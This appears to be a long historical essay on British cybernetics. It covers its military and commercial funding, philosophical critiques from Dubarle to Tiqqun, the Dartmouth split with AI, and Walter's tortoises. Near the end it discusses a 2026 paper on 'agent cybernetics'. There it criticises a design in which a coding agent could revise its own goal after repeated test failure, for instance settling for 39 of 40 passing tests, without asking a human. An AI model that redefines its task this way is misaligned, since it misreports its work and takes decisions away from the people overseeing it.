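| Musicolour, 1953–1957 | Theatres, nightclubs and a business partner, Cecil Landau |
| Beer's cybernetics group, 1950s | United Steel |
| SAKI, from 1956 | Firms that bought or leased about fifty machines |
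| Pask's research on group teaching, by 1961 | US Air Force |
| Pask's other contracts | US Army and Navy, Ministry of Defence, Home Office, Road Research Laboratory, Department of Employment and Social Science Research Council |
| Biological Computer Laboratory, 1958–1974 | Mainly the US Office of Naval Research and the US Air Force |

Ashby moved to the Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois in 1961, and Pask continued his work on iron threads there. The laboratory depended on American military money, but Ashby had built the homeostat and published both of his books on cybernetics before he arrived. His best-known result from Illinois is the good regulator theorem.

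Beer had persuaded United Steel to set up his research group in Sheffield. The company stood to gain from better ways to run a mill, but it probably didn't ask for an ear made of iron threads, which Beer worked on at night.

### The Ratio Club's war

The Ratio Club, where Ashby and Walter met engineers and mathematicians, had no patron. Its members ate in a hospital basement at their own expense. Philip Woodward, a mathematician who worked on radar, had to use some of his annual leave to attend, and Walter had trouble paying for the train from Bristol.

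But most of them had spent the war in military research. In *The Ratio Club*, Husbands and Holland name nine members who worked on radar, including Walter, and two who worked on tracking targets for guns. Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who later wrote about machines more intelligent than people, had broken codes at Bletchley Park. That makes at least 13 of the 21 members. Most of the others had been doctors or medical researchers.

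Some of them continued this work. During the club's early years, Woodward and Albert Uttley were at the Telecommunications Research Establishment in Malvern, the main British centre for military radar and communications. Good worked for British intelligence and once brought the director of the US National Security Agency to a meeting. When the club visited Malvern in 1955, Uttley's group showed a machine on which an operator used a joystick to chase one moving dot with another. This task closely resembled the test Wiener and Bigelow had built to imitate a pilot.

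The physicist Donald MacKay recalled that during the war he was "grappling with problems in the design of artificial sense organs" for naval guns. Afterwards, people began comparing the brain to a digital computer. MacKay, who had worked with analogue machines, was sure they were wrong, and he went into brain research to find out what kind of system the brain was. Husbands and Holland say that the same projects led some biologists to think of a radar set as an artificial sense organ, and then to ask whether the mathematics of extracting a signal from noise would also explain vision.

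### Bomb-control parts

The sociologist Steve Fuller makes a similar charge about the homeostat. He describes it as four RAF bomb-control units and complains that Pickering radically plays down its military inspiration. The parts mattered because surplus equipment let researchers build machines after the war that they might not otherwise have afforded. Walter bought so much of it that Harold Shipton, an electronics expert still in the RAF, went to Bristol to find out what he was doing with it. Shipton got on so well with Walter that he stayed to work for him.

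Ashby built the homeostat with bomb-control equipment, but the idea came from his theory of adaptation, which he began publishing in 1940. In 1944 he wrote to the psychologist Kenneth Craik that, after some years' work, he had shown how a randomly connected brain could organise itself to preserve itself. The University of Illinois Archives trace the machine to an "isomorphism making machine" in his journal for 1946. That year, Turing suggested he use a digital computer instead. If Ashby had taken this advice, he could have tested the same theory without bomb-control equipment.

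The part Ashby needed from the RAF was the stepping switch, and telephone exchanges used similar switches. So Fuller is right that a history of the homeostat should mention its parts, but they are evidence of what was cheap in 1948 rather than of what inspired Ashby.

### Amateurs with salaries

Pickering calls the British cyberneticians amateurs. He told Davenport he meant that no institution held them to account, which left them free to follow their imagination. He also acknowledged that there were no jobs or obvious sources of funding for the next generation, which helped push cybernetics to the margins.

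In this limited sense, the description fits Ashby's homeostat and Beer's ponds well. No cybernetics department existed to discourage experiments such as using leeches as industrial equipment. The Ratio Club also valued its informality. It excluded professors so that junior members could speak freely, and it rejected a proposal from Ashby, one of Pickering's examples of an amateur, to become a formal scientific society.

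"Amateur" is a misleading description of how these people made a living. Ashby and Walter had research posts, Beer had the backing of a steel company, and Pask had contracts. Seven of the Ratio Club's members were or became Fellows of the Royal Society. Pickering could reply that he wrote mainly about Ashby, Walter, Beer and Pask, and that neither Beer nor Pask belonged to the club. But then his account describes the freedom of only a few unusual people, some of whom had tolerant patrons.

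He acknowledges the military connection, and told Davenport that for many people it was "a sort of original sin." He found it hard to think of any cybernetician other than Wiener who had refused military work.

### What the money explains

Critics who point to the funding of cybernetics may mean that the money made the work possible, that funders chose the problems or that funding shaped the ideas. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, at least from the late 1950s. Nightclubs could not keep Musicolour going for more than four years, and SAKI made little profit, so Pask's company needed other income. The evidence is even clearer for the Illinois laboratory. It lost much of its support after the US Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military purpose, and it closed in 1974.

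The laboratory's closure also counts against the idea that military sponsors had always chosen its problems. If von Foerster's group had been working on what the armed forces needed, it should have had less trouble passing the new test. In the 1950s and 1960s, American military agencies often paid for basic research in the hope that some of it would be useful later, so a laboratory could be well funded without designing anything for military use.

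Customers did choose some problems, such as training key-punch operators and, under the Air Force contract, research on group teaching. But the influence ran both ways, because Pask had begun developing learning machines as an undergraduate and then looked for people to pay for them. The customers' effect on SAKI is easier to see. Beer complained that engineers had taken over the invention and treated it as a machine for teaching people to type, when Pask's real aim had been to join a person and a machine in a stable whole.

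It is harder to show that money shaped the ideas, because a historian has to find an idea that changed after the money arrived. Ashby developed his theory before he received American funding. Pask had already used his principle of two systems adapting to each other in Musicolour, which depended on theatres, nightclubs and a business partner for money and still fell into debt. MacKay is the best example of military influence on ideas, but that influence came from years of daily work on gun-directors, not from a sponsor's preferences. Several other members of the Ratio Club had similar experience, so the war probably shaped British cybernetics more than the later contracts did.

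Pask published his theory of conversation in 1975, after years of military contracts, and his sponsors' interest in training may have influenced it. To find out, someone would have to compare his proposals and progress reports to the Navy with what he was writing for other readers at the time.

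## Philosophers who saw cybernetics as total government

Several European philosophers have objected to cybernetics because, in their view, steering people is already a way of ruling them. For these critics, it matters little who paid for Pask's machines. An early version of this argument appeared in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, about two months after Wiener's book.

### The friar and the governing machine

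Dominique Dubarle, who wrote the article, was a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. In the article, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), he described machines to read to the blind, search libraries, aim anti-aircraft guns, run a postal bank and play chess. Then he asked whether a machine could govern. A state might collect figures on production and markets, estimate how the average person would react to each possible measure, and choose the best one. Dubarle thought the gun predictor proved that a machine could predict human behaviour, and the chess machine proved that it could pick a good move. But Wiener's own predictor had failed, so the evidence that machines could predict behaviour was weaker than Dubarle knew.

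Such a state would not need violence, because it would be the shrewdest player in every game and everyone else would have to choose between ruin and cooperating with its plan.

Dubarle doubted that anyone could build the machine soon, because people change the rules as they play, partly in reaction to the results. His example was the American election that November, when the Gallup poll wrongly predicted that Truman would lose. A pollster can allow for voters' reaction to a forecast only if that reaction stays the same. Suppose 53% of voters favour a candidate, but half a point of her support stays at home for every point by which a published forecast puts her above 50%. A published forecast of 53% leaves her with 51.5%. A pollster who knows how voters react can publish 52%, and she gets 52%. But if voters start reacting more strongly, so that two points stay at home instead of half a point,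 the 52% forecast leaves her with 49%.

Dubarle saw two ways to make people steady enough. Skilled players could exploit the ignorance of the masses, just as a pollster's forecast of 53% would be right if it were kept secret. Or the masses could willingly leave decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state that would use deliberate injustice to produce "statistical happiness" and make Hobbes's Leviathan, the all-powerful state of seventeenth-century philosophy, look like a pleasant joke.

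Wiener quoted Dubarle at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* but saw a different danger. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control by itself. He feared that some people would use it to control the rest, or that leaders would adopt political techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if they had been designed mechanically. He argued that a machine could dominate only a society whose members hardly differed from one another, and that fortunately no society had reached that state. This is less comforting than he intended, because governments have often tried to make people more alike.

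In *Has the cyber-world become a reality?*, Triclot says that one of Wiener's political principles was that governing machines are an illusion. But Wiener also thought that a sort of governing machine was already running on both sides of the Cold War. It consisted of officials who treated world politics as one of von Neumann's mathematical games, in which each player assumes that the other will make the best possible move. American newspapers had praised the country's "know-how" since the atomic bomb, but Wiener thought the country was short of "know-what", the ability to decide what its purposes should be.

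### Heidegger and the end of philosophy

Wiener's distinction assumes that people choose the ends and machines provide the means. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger granted that this description of technology is correct, but he thought it missed what was most important. A power station on the Rhine supplies people with electricity, and it also leads them to see the river as a supply of water power. Heidegger called this way of seeing the world enframing. It turns people into stock as well. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but the paper industry's demand for cellulose now determines what he does there. Heidegger named steering and securing as the chief features of this kind of order, ten years before his main lecture on the end of philosophy.

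In that lecture, from 1964, he argued that separate sciences had taken over questions philosophers once asked, such as what it is to be a living thing, a number or a historical event. He saw cybernetics as a way to coordinate these sciences, because it could describe anything in terms of information and control. Polt, in *Heidegger critica a cibernética*, calls it the "master science" in Heidegger's account. For Heidegger, then, philosophy ends because the sciences have completed its work, not because anyone has refuted it.

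Hyperlogos' *Cibernética* quotes the central passage from Heidegger in Joan Stambaugh's English translation. Heidegger defines cybernetics as the theory of how to steer the planning and arrangement of human labour, and says it turns language into an exchange of news and the arts into "regulated-regulating instruments of information".

Heidegger returned to the subject in Athens on 4 April 1967 (Vaughan 2020, *Heidegger's Late Address on Art*). He said cyberneticians had to admit that they could not yet regulate human life as a whole, so for the time being people still functioned as a "factor of disturbance" (translation from Tiqqun's *The Cybernetic Hypothesis*). In Ashby's game, the disturbance is the player whose moves the regulator tries to cancel, and Heidegger thought people now occupied that position. Researchers who studied the future were already gathering everything about people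 that could be planned. Heidegger hoped that art might still point towards "what cannot be planned or steered" (quoted in Polt).

This argument is more careful than the one-word answer, "cybernetics", that Heidegger gave *Der Spiegel* in 1966. The magazine did not publish the interview until 31 May 1976, a few days after his death. Much of it was about his support for the Nazis as rector of Freiburg University. He also said he was not convinced that democracy was the right political system for a technological age.

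That remark shows a weakness in the theory. If enframing happens in the history of thought and no particular person does it, then an elected planning office and a police state differ only superficially, and Wiener's question about who uses the machine against whom becomes irrelevant.

Rindzevičiūtė (2021), in *The Cybernetic Prediction*, makes a different objection. Critics such as Heidegger and the political philosopher Hannah Arendt feared that automation would reduce social action to a technical problem. Rindzevičiūtė cites the historian Debora Hammond's observation that people tend to see cybernetics as deterministic, although it began with chance and statistics. One of Wiener's examples of feedback was a lift that opens its doors only once the cabin has actually arrived, regardless of what its designer expected.

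This shows that cyberneticians did not expect to foresee everything. But it does not address Heidegger's remark about disturbance, because even a regulator that copes well with surprises is meant to cancel them.

### Pay, examinations and passwords

In *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990), the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze wrote about pay and schools rather than metaphysics. The essay never uses the word "cybernetics", but it describes a society that runs on continual correction. It grew out of his 1986 seminar on Michel Foucault, the historian of prisons and hospitals. Foucault had described "disciplinary" institutions that enclose people and shape them to a pattern. Deleuze compared these institutions to moulds, and thought a newer kind of power worked more like a mould that keeps changing shape. He called this modulation.

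| | Discipline | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Work | A standard wage in the factory | Individual salaries that vary with merit and contests |
| School | An examination | Continuous assessment and training that never ends |
| Punishment | A prison cell | An electronic collar and a curfew at home |
| Medicine | A hospital ward | Monitoring of people who may fall ill |

Under discipline, a person finishes school and starts again in the barracks or the factory, while under control nobody finishes anything. Cameron Shackell, of Queensland University of Technology, explains modulation as a kind of gentle steering that leaves people freer to move about but still brings them into useful roles.

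Deleuze also thought that the individual was breaking up into "dividuals", bundles of data that different systems use separately. A French official, Lucien Kalfon, had noticed something similar in 1980, in an article that Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint. The average French person then appeared in about 200 files, and each office knew only the part of the person it dealt with. Kalfon warned that joining the files would create an ideal portrait that people might feel pressure to match.

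The change can free people at first. Neighbourhood clinics and day care let patients leave the hospital, but Deleuze thought they could also become part of a system of control as harsh as confinement. He wrote that the old and new societies each have their own forces of freedom and enslavement, so people should "look for new weapons". He did not claim that the new society was worse.

An invented delivery company shows how modulation can work. It wants 100 couriers on the road each evening, and 20 turn out for every pound it pays per delivery. At £6, it gets 120. Its software cuts the pay by 2.5p for each extra courier, which brings it to £5.50, and 110 turn out. The next evening, the pay is £5.25 and 105 turn out. The pay eventually settles at £5, with 100 couriers. This is negative feedback with *k* = 0.5, the same as in the heating and cooling controller. Nobody has ordered anyone to work,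 and any courier can stay at home.

Now suppose rents rise, so the couriers need more money and 25 turn out for every pound of pay offered. The same rule brings the pay down to £4. The software's perfect adaptation to the couriers' situation has made them worse off.

### Tiqqun against self-regulation

The French collective Tiqqun turned this kind of suspicion into a general theory in 2001. Winn (2010), in *Reading The Cybernetic Hypothesis*, describes a 43-page text in eleven sections that quotes many writers without precise references. The text begins with Dubarle's sentence about a governing machine but omits his doubts that anyone could make one work.

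The "cybernetic hypothesis" is the belief that all biological, physical and social behaviour can be programmed and reprogrammed. Tiqqun thinks it has replaced the liberal belief that private self-interest produces public order. A system stays in balance only if it detects trouble early and corrects it where it starts. A ruler who understands this will want people to speak up, because their complaints are information, and to take responsibility, because they can correct problems more quickly than an official can. Tiqqun therefore regards participation and local autonomy as techniques of rule, and thinks the most efficient subject watches himself for signs that he is a risk to others.

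Tiqqun's best evidence comes from the 1970s. In *The Macroscope* (1975), the French scientist Joël de Rosnay imagined an "eco-society" that was decentralised, communitarian and participatory. His rules for it included using decentralisation to restore the balance of the whole, and preferring objectives to detailed programmes. A manager could follow both rules and still set the objectives. Tiqqun sees the same logic in community policing, which relies on residents to deal with disturbances before they spread.

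Tiqqun concludes that demands for openness and democracy only help the system gather information, and calls instead for "more opacity and more intensity."

This theory is weak because almost anything confirms it. If a government builds prisons, it is suppressing disturbances, and if it gives power to neighbourhoods, it is improving its feedback. Tiqqun even dismisses the demand for papers for all migrants, arguing that papers would make labour more mobile. That may be true, and employers may benefit, but a migrant with papers no longer has to fear deportation. If the theory can't count this as a gain in freedom, it no longer explains what is wrong with domination.

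### What adaptation does not settle

These objections don't rule out the narrower claim that adaptive steering can be a form of domination, and that claim is a serious problem for the adaptation reading. The invented delivery company has much of what Pickering admires in British cybernetics. It has no plan for any particular courier and no theory of why couriers work, and it responds to whatever they do. Deleuze and Tiqqun could therefore accept that every machine Ashby, Beer and Pask built was adaptive without changing their minds.

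The couriers can influence the company, too. If half of them stay home, pay will rise. But the software handles a strike the same way it handles a rainy evening, as a shortage to correct at the lowest price, and the company still decides how many couriers it wants.

Having no foreman does not free the couriers from control. In *Protocol* (2004), Alexander Galloway, the media theorist who warned of the "reticular fallacy", explains how control can survive decentralisation, using the internet as his main example. Data can travel between two computers by many routes, with no central exchange. But the system that translates names into addresses is a tree with a single root, and whoever manages a branch can make the sites below it hard to find. Every computer must also follow the same technical rules to connect.

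Galloway's warning means that we can't tell from an organisation's shape how it treats people, not that hierarchies are kinder. Goodwin raises a related worry about Pickering's heroes. Some of Bateson's ideas reached the counterculture of northern California, and Goodwin says this branch of cybernetics has arguably since become part of the ruling ideology. He adds that Pickering recognises the problem but leaves it aside.

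### Pickering and Hui after Heidegger

Pickering applies the word "enframing" to the dam on the Colorado but not to the British machines, so he reaches the opposite verdict on cybernetics from Heidegger. Heidegger used the word more broadly, objecting to the demand that everything be ready for use, and an engineer can satisfy that demand by adjusting as well as by planning. On Heidegger's account, the operators who time artificial floods to match the sediment may just be ordering the river more skilfully.

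Pask's Musicolour shows where Heidegger and Pickering disagree. The musician and the lights regulated each other, so Heidegger's phrase "regulated-regulating instruments" fits the machine almost literally. Pickering admires Musicolour for this mutual regulation. He is more convincing here, because the performance had no target and nobody could predict how it would turn out. That is close to what Heidegger hoped to find in art. Beer's steel mill did have a target, as do the floods, so Heidegger's description fits them better than Pickering allows.

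Hui accepts more of Heidegger's diagnosis, but he doesn't think we can escape cybernetics by stepping outside it. In *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), he argues that feedback has undone the old contrast between mechanism and organism. An accident can only damage a clock, but a machine that learns may work better after one. Criticisms that defend life against clockwork therefore don't apply to cybernetic machines.

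Hui looks for alternatives within technology. He asks whether different cultures could develop different technologies, each in keeping with its own view of the cosmos and of how people should live. He calls this idea "cosmotechnics". One of his Chinese examples is the cook in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist book. The cook has used the same knife for nineteen years without blunting it, because he guides it through the gaps in an ox's joints instead of hacking through the bone.

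The cook works much as Pickering thinks we should work with nature. But the cook is carving the ox for a lord, and his skill does not change who gives the orders. Hui's proposal is also still largely a plan. To judge it, we would need to see a different view of the cosmos lead to a different payroll system or power grid.

### The machines the critics left out

These philosophers seldom looked closely at a machine. Triclot (2010) shows in *La machine à gouverner* that when Dubarle wrote, there were hardly any computers in the world and none in France. Dubarle took some of his examples from Wiener's book and others from an article by Louis Couffignal, who was designing a French calculator.

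Couffignal organised his machine like an office of human clerks working in parallel, and thought this would avoid the difficult problem of memory. The machine had no stored program and could not use an earlier result to choose its next step. The project failed in 1952. Triclot argues that Dubarle's governing machine was this same office on a world scale. In 1950 Dubarle retreated, telling readers of the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist.

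Tiqqun had far more information but made worse mistakes. Wiener fixed his predictor's weights in advance, but the collective describes it as working like a thermostat, constantly feeding back the gap between desired and actual behaviour. Tiqqun also gives 1953 as the publication date of *The Nerves of Government*, in which the political scientist Karl Deutsch treats government as a flow of information. Rindzevičiūtė gives the correct date, 1963. Cybernetics was already fashionable by then, so the book is better evidence that political scientists borrowed from cybernetics than that its founders had a theory of government.

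Deleuze is less vulnerable to this objection, because he held that machines express a kind of society rather than determine it. But the electronic collar is a poor example of modulation, because it enforces a fixed rule about an enclosed space, with a sensor to check whether the wearer obeys. His other example is closer to modulation. It is a city imagined by his collaborator Félix Guattari, where a card opens a barrier on one day but not on another.

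Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group of anti-technology writers in Grenoble, thought France had reached this point in 2021, when people had to show a Covid pass on their phones to enter many public places. But the software only checked whether each person met one published rule, which was the same for everyone, and showed green or red. Citizens could read the rule, argue about it and vote against the government that made it, whereas a courier whose pay falls by 25p overnight may not even know there is a rule.

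## Dartmouth 1956 and the split between cybernetics and AI

In 1964 Heidegger expected cybernetics to coordinate all the other sciences, but nearly a decade earlier some of the Americans who founded artificial intelligence were already trying to get away from it. Admirers of British cybernetics sometimes call it the path that AI failed to take, and Pickering's contrast between the homeostat and the reasoning brain of early AI encourages this view. The view implies that the two fields split at some point and that AI went without something valuable afterwards. The usual candidate for the split is a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College.

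### Choosing the name

John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, proposed the workshop and applied to the Rockefeller Foundation for money with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Shannon. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

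McCarthy gave two explanations for the name "artificial intelligence", both more than thirty years later. One is in a 1987 memo, *The Dartmouth Conference*, where he recalled editing a collection of papers with Shannon. Shannon thought any title that suggested machine intelligence would seem arrogant, so they called it *Automata Studies*. Ashby, MacKay and Uttley of the Ratio Club contributed, Ashby with a design for an intelligence amplifier. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, and he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" for the workshop by stating its aim openly.

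The memo does not mention cybernetics. But in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays, McCarthy wrote that one reason for the name was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to accept Wiener as a guru or have to argue with him. Both explanations may be true, but they are late recollections. The name also did not unite the field at once, since Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the most successful participants, kept saying "complex information processing" for some years.

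### Who came from cybernetics

In *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, Grace Solomonoff works out who attended from the notes of two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More. Ray's list of 20 people includes Ashby, McCulloch and Wiener's former collaborator Bigelow. MacKay had planned to come but did not. Wiener is not on Ray's list, but More put him thirtieth on a longer list that also included people whose attendance someone had suggested.

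Most sessions had between three and eight people. Ashby spoke on 23 July to McCarthy, Minsky, More and Ray Solomonoff. He described the homeostat and admitted its weaknesses, including the long searches that larger versions would need. He was fascinated that a table of random numbers could supply everything one wanted, leaving only the problem of selection. McCarthy also thought the real problem was search, and Solomonoff noted that Ashby "feels the same but has fewer ideas".

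So Ashby and McCarthy agreed on the difficulty. The Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, dealt with it another way. It looked for proofs of theorems in logic by rearranging symbols, and used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide what to try. If a proof takes six steps and there are ten possible moves at each, a blind search may have to go through a million sequences. If a heuristic leaves three moves at each step, there are only 729, though the heuristic may discard the move that would have worked.

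The founders of AI also wanted to write programs instead of building machines. They reasoned in their proposal that if a machine can do a job, a programmer can make a computer simulate the machine, which is close to what Turing had told Ashby in 1946. McCarthy later said that Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby, MacKay and even von Neumann had not thought in those terms.

The proposal also includes the speculation that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, which is the representational view that Pickering contrasts with cybernetics. But it lists "neuron nets" as a topic too, and mentions work on them by McCulloch, Pitts and Uttley. Minsky had already built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. He later said that Ray Solomonoff's ideas about symbols had completely replaced this approach in his own work, so he moved from one programme to the other because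 he changed his mind.

Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, thinks the workshop helped distinguish AI from related efforts. McCarthy's memo supports a modest version of this claim. He recalled "no real joint work" and wrote that those already working on AI mainly continued as before. The workshop gave AI its name, but it did not cause the split with cybernetics by itself.

### Walter's two-valve animals

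Walter's tortoises are the best example of what the symbolic programme left out. Walter could not build a model with as many parts as the brain, which he estimated had ten billion cells, so he asked whether the connections between cells might matter more than their number. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* reports that he reasoned even two cells could produce seven kinds of behaviour, depending on how each affected the other.

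Each tortoise had three wheels. One motor drove the front wheel and another turned it, always in the same direction. A photoelectric cell turned with the wheel, so it always faced the way the tortoise was heading. Two miniature valves amplified the cell's signal in sequence. A moderate light switched a relay only after both stages of amplification, while a bright light could switch a second relay after one.

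| Situation | Driving motor | Steering motor | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Half speed | Full speed | Wanders in loops, scanning for light |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | Heads towards the light |
| Bright light | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |
| Obstacle or steep slope | Alternates between speeds | Switches on and off | Pushes, turns and recoils until free |

The tortoise usually approached a light indirectly. It drifted to one side until it lost sight of the light, scanned round to find it again, and then started on a better heading. If it hit something, its loose shell closed a switch that fed the second valve's output back into the first. This positive feedback made the relays open and close about once a second and stopped the valves from amplifying the signal from the light, so the tortoise did not respond to light until it was free.

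Walter photographed the tortoises in the dark with candles on their backs, which left trails of light on the film. Holland finds that the trails largely support Walter's descriptions. They show a tortoise exploring, finding its way round an obstacle and entering its hutch.

They do not support Walter's claim that a tortoise danced in front of a mirror in a way that amounted to self-recognition. The candle was much brighter than the headlamp that was supposed to produce the dance, and the trail looks more like that of a robot approaching a light and bumping into the glass. There is also no record of a tortoise completing the cycle of running down, returning to the hutch, recharging and leaving. For a BBC newsreel, someone almost certainly disabled the steering of Elsie, the second tortoise, to make it run straight home. According to the Science Museum's *tortoises and turing*, Turing and his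 friends saw the tortoises during the Festival of Britain and found them rather unresponsive.

Even this peaceful-looking machine had a military connection. Walter traced the idea to a wartime talk with Craik, who was studying the aiming errors of air gunners. Boden reports in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* that Walter also thought his machines could be adapted for "a better 'self-directing missile'".

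### From the tortoises to Brooks

Brooks built his robots from simple behaviours that ran at the same time, and some could override others. A robot might wander until it came near a wall, and then its avoidance behaviour would take over. It did not need a central model of the room. *Intelligence without Representation* gives Brooks's view that, to a large extent, "the state of the world determines the action of the Creature".

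Boden finds an equivalent analysis in an unpublished manuscript that Walter wrote in about 1961. Walter explained how a tortoise used four reflexes, some of which took priority over others, to get past an obstacle and reach a light.

Accounts of Brooks's boyhood attempts to build such machines differ. *W. Grey Walter and his Turtle Robots* says he read *The Living Brain* and built his own versions. Jackson (1999), in *He saw that it was good*, says he tried to build a tortoise out of ice-cream tubs at 14 but never got it to work.

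This link is real, but it is not a continuous tradition. Boden says scientists commonly dismissed the tortoises as toys for nearly thirty years. Newspapers had exaggerated their importance, and Walter never published a full account of the theory behind them.

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that the design of computers had shaped AI's models of thought, and that biological intelligence was completely different. He was criticising how AI researchers used computers, not the fact that they used them.

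### Why cybernetics declined

In The Open University's *Conclusion*, a former AI researcher recalls that colleagues in the mid-1980s casually dismissed cybernetics as a theory with few achievements. The researcher now thinks this dismissal was arrogant and wrong, but it raises the question of why AI had more achievements to show.

In his review, McCarthy credits AI's growth to money and to one helpful official, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Around 1960, Licklider argued that the American military was building large command systems without supporting the science behind them. ARPA, a new defence research agency, offered to create a budget for that science if he would run it. McCarthy thought AI would have grown much more slowly if it had had to persuade committees of physicists and psychologists. But cyberneticians had military money too, and the Mansfield Amendment hurt civilian computer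 research as well as the Illinois laboratory. By then AI was better able to survive a cut because it had more laboratories and students.

The name "artificial intelligence" helped to create the field's institutions. In 1958 McCarthy and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner at MIT that they wanted to start an AI laboratory, and he was enthusiastic. McCarthy thought that without Dartmouth they would have met "a blank stare". In Britain, the Ratio Club, a cybernetics group, had refused to become even a formal society.

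Personal quarrels explain less of the split. Wiener broke with McCulloch and Pitts in the early 1950s, which divided the American cyberneticians, and McCarthy wanted to avoid Wiener. Walter told a colleague in 1947 that Wiener's circle thought along the same lines as Craik but "with much less sparkle and humour". But there was also friction among the founders of AI. Newell and Simon did not know that Minsky had taken his symbolic ideas from Ray Solomonoff, and Grace Solomonoff suspects this caused bad feeling.

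Technical limits mattered more. Ashby never got DAMS to work as he wanted, and Boden says the electronics of the time were too primitive for anyone to explore the implications of the tortoises. Symbolic programs had limits too, because their searches grew exponentially, but a programmer could change a rule without rewiring a machine. Arthur Samuel of IBM kept improving a draughts program until it played better than he did. This ease of revision and ARPA's money reinforced each other, because computers were expensive and successful programs attracted more support.

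Shalizi's explanation is that other sciences absorbed the ideas of cybernetics. His notebook entry *Cybernetics* gives the example of *Spikes*, a book on how nerve cells carry information. He thinks people would once have hailed it as a masterwork of biological cybernetics, but now it is just good neuroscience. Absorption does not explain why the departments were missing, though, since every science uses statistics and there are still departments of statistics.

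### Feedback under other names

Neural networks, which Minsky had given up, later became the basis of most AI, and they learn by feedback. Suppose an artificial neuron multiplies its input by a weight. The input is 2, the weight is 1 and the correct output is 10. The actual output is 2, so the error is 8. A simple learning rule changes the weight by

learning rate × error × input.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 1.6, to 2.6. The output becomes 5.2 and the error falls to 4.8, then to 2.88 after the next update. Each error is 60% of the last, as in the heating and cooling controller with *k* = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.6, each error is −1.4 times the last, so the neuron overshoots by more each time.

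Bernard Widrow, who apparently visited the Dartmouth workshop, published this rule with Ted Hoff in 1960. Over many examples, its small corrections bring the weights close to those that minimise the mean squared error. Wiener had calculated such weights all at once for his predictor. Modern networks pass similar corrections back through many layers.

Reinforcement learning is also close to cybernetics. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to get more. Ashby trained the homeostat in roughly this way, but a graded reward lets a program improve gradually, which the homeostat could not do.

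AI therefore took much of the cybernetic path under other names, on the machines McCarthy preferred. Rochester was already simulating nerve cells on a computer in 1956, but networks became powerful only when computers were vastly faster and had far more data to learn from. More money for cybernetics in 1956 might have brought this forward, though the hardware would still have delayed it.

A tortoise's body helped control its behavior, because its shell was also its touch sensor and its eye turned with its wheel. Mainstream AI neglected this role of the body for decades, but Brooks and later roboticists revived it.

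AI also has less of the continuous coupling found in the homeostat and SAKI, which kept changing their settings during use. A neural network's weights usually stay fixed after training. But Wiener's predictor also had fixed weights, so AI has lost this coupling only in comparison with some cybernetic machines.

The same is true of the attitude to control that Pickering admires. In reinforcement learning, a person outside the system usually chooses the reward. Most AI therefore lacks the two-way relationship of Musicolour, but most of cybernetics lacked it too.

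### The case for "agent cybernetics"

In May 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues, a group of researchers in Asia, argued in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* that AI still needs cybernetics. They discuss agents in which a language model uses tools over thousands of steps to write software, operate a computer or do research. They say engineers have built these agents by trial and error, and that cybernetics can explain when the agents will stay on task. They also call reinforcement learning "a special case of cybernetics".

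The paper turns six cybernetic ideas into design principles. The clearest is feedback. An agent may edit a program, see that a test has failed, and carry on with its original plan. Wang and colleagues would make the surrounding software reject the next edit until the agent has diagnosed the failure. They would also remind the agent of its original instructions every 20 to 50 steps to keep it on task. An agent would need both high confidence and a person's approval before deleting files. They think the easiest and most valuable addition would be a monitor that detects when an agent keeps repeating itself.

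These suggestions are sensible, but Wang and colleagues support them with arguments, not experiments. They call the recommendations falsifiable, and someone could test one by running the same agent on several hundred tasks with and without the compulsory diagnosis. They anticipate the objection that engineers already do many of these things, and reply that cybernetics explains why the methods work. But a successful method is easy to explain afterwards, so the theory would be more convincing if it predicted a result that experienced engineers did not expect.

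They overstate the law of requisite variety. They say that an agent can complete tasks robustly only if its variety is at least as great as its environment's. Like Pickering's version of the law, this leaves out how many outcomes are acceptable. Someone who asks an agent to book a train does not care about most of the internet, so the agent does not need a different response to every page on it.

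The paper also changes Ashby's idea of ultrastability. The homeostat could replace its settings but not the limits that defined success. In the paper's version, a slow outer loop can revise the goal after repeated failure. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a program pass 40 tests, and one test keeps failing. A homeostat-like agent would try another method, but an agent that could revise its goal might decide that 39 were enough.

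Wang and colleagues see this danger. They require research agents to have evidence and explicit confirmation before adopting a new question. But they offer coding agents "goal reformulation or human escalation", so a coding agent could sometimes reformulate its goal without asking a human, which in Ashby's game is the controller's job rather than the regulator's.

Von Foerster's second-order cybernetics held that observers belong to the systems they study. Wang and colleagues turn this into a regulator that supervises another regulator. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the agent's behaviour. They recommend making the reward model more faithful to what people want. Pask would also have wanted to know how working with the agent changes what people want, but none of the six principles involves finding this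 out.

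## From Wiener's 1960 warning to the AI control problem

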